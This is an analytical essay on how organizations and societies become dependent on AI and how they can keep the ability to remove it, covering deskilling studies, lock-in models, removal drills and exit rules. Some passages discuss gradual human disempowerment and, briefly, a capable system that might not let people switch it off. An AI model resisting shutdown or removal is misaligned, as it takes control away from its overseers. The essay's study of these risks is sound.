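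*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the much broader argument that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions will need people less, and people will lose influence they may never have realized they had. The paper compares this future to the situation in states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

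In Emerson's terms, people come to depend more on AI while the institutions that could remove it depend less on people. The workers in the tobacco factories could at least stop production by going on strike, but people can't make that threat if nobody needs their work.

Competition drives this process, because a company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. It takes years to train a human expert, but a company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing power. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes replacing people with AI even more attractive.

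Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could struggle to stop this even if they noticed it, because losing influence in one area weakens them in the others. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, for example, but companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on shaping policy and public opinion. If the state instead taxes AI and pays everyone an income, citizens will depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

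This shows how AI could become very hard to remove without any plot by companies or machines. It is less convincing as a forecast because it assumes that AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost everything. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI to a power grid, which a country can't shut off without immense harm. They expect dependence to grow through a series of small decisions that each save time or money. The comparison captures how harmful removal could be, but a grid doesn't make decisions, so few people worry that they may need to shut it off to stop it from making bad ones.

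Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse, including societal dependence, and four reversible. The almost irreversible ones include the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in training methods, since nobody can recall published weights or make researchers forget a discovery. If the ratings are right, a society that relies heavily on AI could still give it up, but doing so would be slow and very disruptive.

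### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, in which each change reinforces the next, leave out the people who would fight back. Past technologies met organized resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

Jedlička thinks AI could produce two opposing blocs. "AI-loyalists" would include people whose living depends on the industry, while an anti-AI movement would attract those who had lost their jobs or their autonomy. Both blocs could grow stronger because people get attached to a companion that responds to them but also resent anything that seems to limit their freedom.

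The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask whether people would coordinate, and they expect AI-powered surveillance and policing to make protest and revolution less effective. But Jedlička is right that they say little about what organized opponents might achieve before that happens. Local campaigns have already helped block or delay data centre projects worth many billions of dollars, and most Americans think AI is developing too fast.

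The two blocs are harder to find, because people who fight over data centres often care more about electricity bills or construction work than about AI. The most devoted defenders of any AI model so far, the GPT-4o campaigners, spent months fighting its developer, so they would be awkward allies for the industry.

Resistance also doesn't guarantee that people can remove a technology. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. If Jedlička is right about a bloc of AI-loyalists, AI will be harder to remove, because that bloc would itself be a dependent constituency. Jedlička also accepts that the gradual path could continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it. By then, fewer people might be able to manage without AI.

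### Staying with AI when it gets worse

People might keep using AI even if they would all be better off without it. The economist Brian Arthur showed that an inferior product can keep its market once enough people have adopted it, because its users have learned how it works, other products are compatible with it, and large-scale production makes it cheap.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies this idea to people who let AI do their work without checking it. Someone who checks everything works more slowly, and may have to stop checking to keep up with everyone else. The payoff from using AI is:

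U(n) = P(n)/C + r × n

Here n is the share of people who use AI, P is its success rate, C is the effort required, and r is how much a user gains from other people's adoption. Hila's version includes a decline in quality as more people join, which Arthur's did not. The success rate eventually falls because unchecked errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them.

This can trap people. Suppose that AI and the alternative each have a cost of 1 and that r is 0.5. AI's success rate is 0.9 − 0.3n, and the alternative's is always 0.8. The payoff is then 0.9 − 0.3n + 0.5n for AI and 0.8 + 0.5(1 − n) for the alternative.

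| Share using AI | AI's success rate | Payoff from AI | Payoff from the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 1.08 | 0.85 |

When 90 percent of people use AI, it succeeds less often than the alternative, at a rate of 0.63 against 0.8. But anyone who gives it up alone gets a payoff of about 0.85 instead of 1.08, although each person would get 1.3 if everyone switched. The alternative becomes the better choice only when AI's share falls below about 57 percent, so roughly a third of the whole population would have to switch together.

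The example doesn't explain how so many people came to use AI, since the alternative has a higher payoff at first. Very cheap temporary access could push adoption past 57 percent. A saving in effort could too, but it might also remove the trap. If AI took half the effort, its payoff would be at least 1.7 at any level of adoption, which is higher than the alternative's payoff ever gets. Hila's paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate these quantities, so it shows that a trap is possible but not that one exists. The equation also leaves out new models, which might improve faster than unchecked errors spread.

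Hila describes two better outcomes. A persistent minority may keep checking AI's work, or institutions may require checking. The trap is more likely to apply to AI as a whole than to one supplier, because colleagues can usually keep up with one another while using different chatbots.

The example assumes that the alternative stays as good as it was, but people who stop practising a skill get worse at it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this loss. In the model, people hand more tasks to AI when it is better than they are, and their skill fades as they practise less. Average human skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays above 0.8 as long as AI's ability is below 0.8, but drops to 0.16 when AI's ability reaches 0.9. If the AI is removed at that point, skill recovers very slowly, because people need some skill to learn more.

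The evidence is too thin to support such a precise threshold. Park and colleagues fitted each of their four main examples to a single measurement, though many other models would fit equally well. They also fitted mathematics scores from 15 countries, but they used internet access to represent how much work people had handed over, and much else happened to schools between 2003 and 2022. One of the four measurements is worrying even without the model. After 12 weeks of working with AI, 19 experienced endoscopists working without it detected precancerous growths at a rate 21 percent lower than before. That is a large loss of skill in a short time, though the figure doesn't show how quickly the doctors could regain it.

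## Early signs of entrenchment and measures against it

An organization can usually drop an AI system easily in its first months but may find this very hard a few years later. To remain able to drop it, the organization has to notice that this is getting harder while staff still remember how they worked before and other suppliers still want the contract. Past cases suggest six things to watch.

| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent cause |
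|---|---|---|
| No tested substitute | Count the tasks that staff have actually run on another system, or by hand, in the past year | The system is new, or the task matters too little to justify a test |
| Rising replacement time | Time a trial switch at each contract renewal and compare it with the last one | Stricter security reviews, or a system that now does more useful work |
| Loss of staff skill | Score the same staff on similar cases without AI every few months | Harder cases, heavier workloads, or attention that has moved to other useful skills |
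| Overseers who rely on the system's own reports | Work out what share of the performance figures someone could reproduce without the supplier | A small office with nobody trained to run tests |
| Free offers before a price rise | Compare the renewal price with a rival's price plus the cost of switching | An ordinary trial, or a real rise in the supplier's costs |
| Supporters organized by the supplier | Find out who pays for the campaign and who drafts its letters | Satisfied customers who would have spoken up anyway |

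These signs come from cases already known to be difficult, and nobody has tested how well they predict the difficulty of a removal. They will also produce false alarms. In February 2026 the Pentagon had no tested substitute for Claude on its classified networks, yet it removed Claude in about seven months. A sign that gets worse from one year to the next is probably stronger evidence of entrenchment than a bad reading in a single year.

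Timing a real switch is better than asking people how long one would take. Maven, for example, replaced Claude in much less time than one contractor had predicted. The size of a price rise also matters. A supplier that raises its price to just below the sum of a rival's price and the cost of switching is probably charging for the difficulty of leaving, whereas a smaller rise may only mean that a trial period has ended.

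The last sign depends on who does the organizing. Lockheed's map of F-22 jobs would count because the company produced most of the figures the fighter's defenders used. The campaign for GPT-4o would not, because its members organized themselves and fought the developer.

### Did AI make doctors worse at colonoscopy?

The best-known attempt to measure lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), whose results Park and colleagues used in their model. The study used past records from four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

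All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. They compared about three months before the AI arrived with three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to it.

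| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent is 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The last row makes the result harder to interpret. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas less often than before they started using it, though that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive and the AI only partly made up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would also have lowered both of the later figures.

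The patients or the working conditions may have changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the free time to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload might have tired the doctors. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

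The two centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls. This could be regression to the mean, since a more ordinary quarter tends to follow an unusually good one. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way.

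A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI. Once they stopped using it, their rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was no better or worse than at the start.

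The Norwegian results do not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, they are compatible with a fall to about 23 percent. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and all of them had more practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may fade once the AI has gone. A planned removal would then do less harm than the Polish figures imply. This recovery would help less in an emergency, when the first few weeks matter most, and the Norwegian figures are averages over a much longer period that don't show those weeks separately.

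### A removal drill

An organization can find out how it would manage in those first weeks by holding a removal drill. Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a day and handles all of them with AI. Without it, the staff can handle 600. The backlog after a sudden removal is then:

backlog = (cases arriving each day − cases staff can handle without AI) × days until a replacement works

The office falls behind by 400 cases a day. Choosing, buying and installing a replacement might take 60 days, while a second supplier that already has a contract and security approval might take over in 10.

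| | No preparation | Second supplier ready |
|---|---|---|
| Days until replacement | 60 | 10 |
| Backlog | 24,000 cases | 4,000 cases |
| Time to clear it at 100 extra cases a day | 240 days | 40 days |

The disruption lasts much longer than the outage. The new system can handle only the 1,000 cases that arrive each day, so the backlog stays until the office finds extra capacity.

Preparation prevents 20,000 delays each time the office loses its system. Whether that is worth the money depends on how often this happens and how much a delay costs. Suppose each delay costs $25 in overtime and complaints, so the second supplier saves $500,000 per removal. If keeping that supplier ready costs $100,000 a year, it pays for itself when the office expects a sudden removal at least once every five years. If the cases are benefit claims and each delay does $100 of harm to someone waiting for rent money,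 one removal in 20 years is enough. At $5 a case, the office would have to lose its system every year to justify the expense.

The office won't know whether its staff can handle 600 cases a day until it tests them. A one-day drill for all staff would delay about 400 cases, while a drill for a tenth of them would delay about 40. If the drill shows that the staff can handle only 500 cases a day, the expected backlog without preparation rises from 24,000 to 30,000. A hospital should start with old or simulated cases, because a mistake with a real one could kill a patient.

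Drills can mislead too. Staff who know the date can finish the hard cases the day before, and a one-day drill will miss a report that the system produces only at the end of the month. Staff may also work harder for a day than they could for two months.

A second supplier doesn't help if every available model shares a dangerous fault. In that case, only trained staff can reduce the backlog. With enough staff to handle 700 cases a day by hand, the 60-day backlog would fall to 18,000 cases.

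### Expiry dates

If a system has an expiry date, its supporters have to act to keep it, much as opponents of a base closure had to act to stop it under the base closure procedure. In Lewis's data, agencies designed to be temporary were abolished at nearly four times the usual rate, though many probably had temporary jobs to do.

Legislatures often renew agencies that they had scheduled to close. Since 1977, Texas has set a closing date for most of its agencies, usually every 12 years, and an agency closes on that date unless the legislature votes to continue it. The state has abolished about 40 agencies this way and merged or transferred about 50 more, but it renews most of those it reviews. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and about three dozen states followed within five years. Several later dropped or suspended their reviews because the reviews took a lot of work and closed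 few agencies.

AI contracts show the same tendency. Google's 47-cent offer to US agencies, for example, was extended twice. Each extension was a good deal for the agencies, so an end date alone does little. A customer that waits until the last month has no time to test alternatives, so it renews. A better rule would make renewal depend on a recent drill, with results due several months before the contract ends.

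Agencies sometimes retire AI systems without resistance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four federal agencies, which had retired three of them by February 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost. The tool had never entered regular use, so few people could have depended on it. The department kept no record of what it had learned, although it was buying other AI tools for suicide prevention.

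### Exit plans and portability rules

Three sets of rules are now meant to make it easier for customers to leave their suppliers. The broadest is the European Union's Data Act, whose switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. They cover cloud services, which probably include many AI products that customers use over the internet.

Under the Data Act, a customer can leave with no more than two months' notice. The supplier then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically impossible. It must keep the customer's data available for at least another 30 days. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for switching. For basic computing services, the old supplier must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results from the new one. Other services must provide open interfaces and let customers export their data in a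 common format.

The Data Act's right to export data does not cover the supplier's own trade secrets. A customer could therefore take its documents and chat records but not the model, and would still have to rewrite its prompts and retrain its staff. The Act also allows a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

Suppliers have complied most visibly on fees. In early 2024, soon after the Act became law, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers to move their data out. But fees may not have been the main obstacle to switching. Britain's competition regulator reported in 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch supplier in a year. Many may be satisfied, but others probably stay because of the work involved in moving.

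The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It requires them to have an exit plan for any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. Before signing a contract with such a supplier, a firm has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. The contract must require the supplier to continue its service during a transition period. The firm must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its own business or harming its clients. It has to identify alternatives, write a plan for moving to them, test the plan "sufficiently" and review it regularly.

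DORA comes closest to requiring a removal drill, but the word "sufficiently" is vague. A bank might satisfy its supervisor by having managers talk through the plan in a meeting. The early evidence on compliance concerns a simpler duty, keeping a register of technology suppliers. In a 2024 rehearsal with about 1,000 firms, only 6.5 percent of the registers passed every data check, though about half of the rest failed fewer than five of the 116 checks. The rehearsal took place before the law applied and did not test whether firms could leave a supplier.

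In the United States, the main rules are in OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (memorandum M-25-22, 2025). It applies to contracts from tenders issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to renew them. Contracts must include terms that reduce the risk of getting stuck with one supplier, such as requirements to hand over knowledge, make data and models portable, and give the agency rights to code produced under the contract.

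OMB also tells agencies to decide, where practicable, what would make them stop using a system, such as higher costs or worse performance. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should plan the transfer of its data with the supplier. The memorandum does not require a second supplier or a test of the exit plan.

It exempts national security systems, so it would not have covered Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. It also exempts common commercial products that happen to contain AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. An AI feature could therefore become part of everybody's work through office software without anyone planning for its removal.

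There is little evidence yet on whether agencies follow the memorandum. The contracts in GAO's review date from 2018 to early 2025, before the memorandum took effect, but they show the kind of problem it is meant to prevent. The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share its AI's assessments of disaster damage with other federal and state bodies because it had not obtained the necessary data rights. The Army, by contrast, could still refuse when one supplier of a targeting system for its combat vehicles proposed a licence fee of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total.

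### The cost of a second supplier

The Pentagon's remedy for its reliance on Claude is to have several suppliers. Maven's managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency began in a similar way, giving small contracts to several AI companies and testing their products before making larger purchases. A small contract costs much less than a duplicate system but gives less assurance that the company could take over the whole job.

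Running several systems at once is harder. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) draws on interviews with officials at 24 federal agencies about buying cloud services. Eleven agencies reported technical problems with using more than one supplier, such as getting the systems to work together, and 17 said they had to change how they managed their technology to control cloud costs. Cloud storage is simpler to replace than an AI system that staff have spent years adapting to, so the problems with AI may well be greater.

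An organization could also write its own replacement software, since AI has made programming much cheaper. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, points out that such an organization owns its code but depends on the company whose AI writes and maintains it. Writing software is usually the smaller part of its cost anyway, since running and maintaining it takes 60 to 80 percent by the estimates Klotz cites most often.

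Common technical standards can make it cheaper to use a second supplier. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives AI systems a standard way to connect to data and other software, so a customer should have less to rebuild when it changes models. But somebody has to control the standard, and Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) report in *Agentic AI* that the protocol now belongs to an industry foundation. Technology companies sit on its governing board, and user groups have no formal place there.

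Gamba and colleagues compare this with earlier software that acted for its users. Spam filters became much better, but an industry forum closed to users came to set many of the rules, and organized opposition to them collapsed. In 2019 Google announced changes to its Chrome browser that limited what ad blockers could do. People who wanted a full blocker could still switch to Firefox, which had kept the older design. A standard may therefore be very hard to change even when it makes any one supplier easy to leave.

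### Keeping skills and checking performance

If AI does make people less able to work without it, regular practice is the obvious remedy. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off and separate tracking by hospitals of doctors' results with and without it. They don't think every loss of skill is harmful, because a doctor who spends less time searching for growths may spend more examining hidden parts of the bowel. The loss becomes dangerous when the hospital does not keep the skills it would need if the AI failed.

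When doctors practise without AI, their patients miss any benefit it would have given. In the Norwegian trial, AI clearly helped only the less experienced doctors. Hospitals might therefore ask experienced doctors to do most of their unaided work on real patients and let trainees practise without AI on recorded examinations.

Independent tests are a measure against information control. OMB requires agencies that run their own evaluations to choose their own test data. The data should resemble real cases, and the supplier should not be able to see it. An agency can let the supplier do the testing where that makes more sense, but the agency must then watch closely and ask for enough detail to check the results.

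Many agencies may have to take that option. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said they had trouble accessing experts such as data scientists. Contracts can also limit testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, but the existing contract did not let the agency require the supplier to test the tool after the purchase.

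### Endings for attached users

None of these measures helps someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend that exists in only one model.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied how people in five Reddit communities describe losing an AI companion. Of 500 randomly sampled posts, 50 discussed an ending or a major disruption. People who saw their companion as very human tended to grieve more intensely. Those who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure than those who lost a companion through a company's decision. This doesn't prove that choosing the ending helped, since people who choose to leave may be less attached or more ready to move on.

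The researchers found that no major companion platform had a deliberate way to end the relationship, so they designed prototypes that did. In one, the companion is a cloud with few human features, and the user knows from the start that its life is limited. Others clearly mark role-play as fiction or have the companion help its user practise for conversations with real people. When the relationship ends, the user should keep some skills that are useful in other relationships. The researchers have not shown that these prototypes reduce grief, and a company that earns money from long relationships would have little reason to adopt them.

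Users who thought a change was reversible often got stuck trying to repair their companion. This complicates keeping removals reversible for safety or fairness. The return of GPT-4o in 2025 gave its users good reason to hope that another protest would work. Developers can still keep an old model's weights, but they should probably tell users whether they intend to offer it again. With little effort, they could also set a firm removal date and give users time to save old conversations and say goodbye.

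### When removal is too easy

Anything that makes an organization easier to remove also gives more power to whoever can order the removal. A supplier that knows the government could replace it in ten days will find it harder to refuse an improper request. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and such a punishment disrupts the government's own work less when other suppliers are ready. FBI directors have a similar problem, since the law limits their term but does not protect them from dismissal.

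Expiry dates can also become a bargaining tool. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing five agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. Hardly anybody wanted the state to stop licensing doctors, but the lieutenant governor had held up the renewal to gain leverage for unrelated bills. The governor had to call a special session to keep the agencies open.

One safeguard is to make the shutdown switch easy to use but require a written reason and a quick independent review. In an emergency, the review can come after the shutdown. Courts acted too late to save USAID, but a wrongly removed AI system should be easier to restore if the developer has kept the weights and the customer has kept its data and settings.

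### Would the warning come in time?

All of this depends on somebody noticing the problem early enough, but there may be no reliable warning before a point of no return. If skill can collapse as suddenly as it does in Park and colleagues' model, the signs in the table could all look acceptable the year before the collapse.

An organization doesn't need to predict the point of no return if it keeps a safe distance from it. Suppose the office with 1,000 cases a day could survive a backlog of 10,000. If its staff can handle 600 cases a day without AI, it has 25 days to find a replacement. At 500 it has 20 days, and at 200 it has 12 and a half. The 60-day replacement was too slow from the beginning, and the office could have learned that from its first drill. The 10-day supplier remains just fast enough even if the staff lose all ability to work without AI.

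*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a similar answer for society as a whole. People who hand work to AI do not necessarily lose control permanently, because they may still have the right to decide, a replacement to turn to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Regulators can check for each of these today without knowing where the point of no return lies.

However, twenty offices might each pass their drill by relying on the same second supplier, which could not serve them all if they switched in the same week. Only a regulator or a joint drill would reveal that. Drills also test only whether people can manage without an AI system, not whether a much more capable system would let them switch it off.

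A safety margin also does not help with a single irreversible act. Barnett rates publishing the weights of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and once a developer has done it, it is too late to look for signs of dependence. The developer therefore has to test the model and decide whether it is safe to release before anyone outside the company has a copy.
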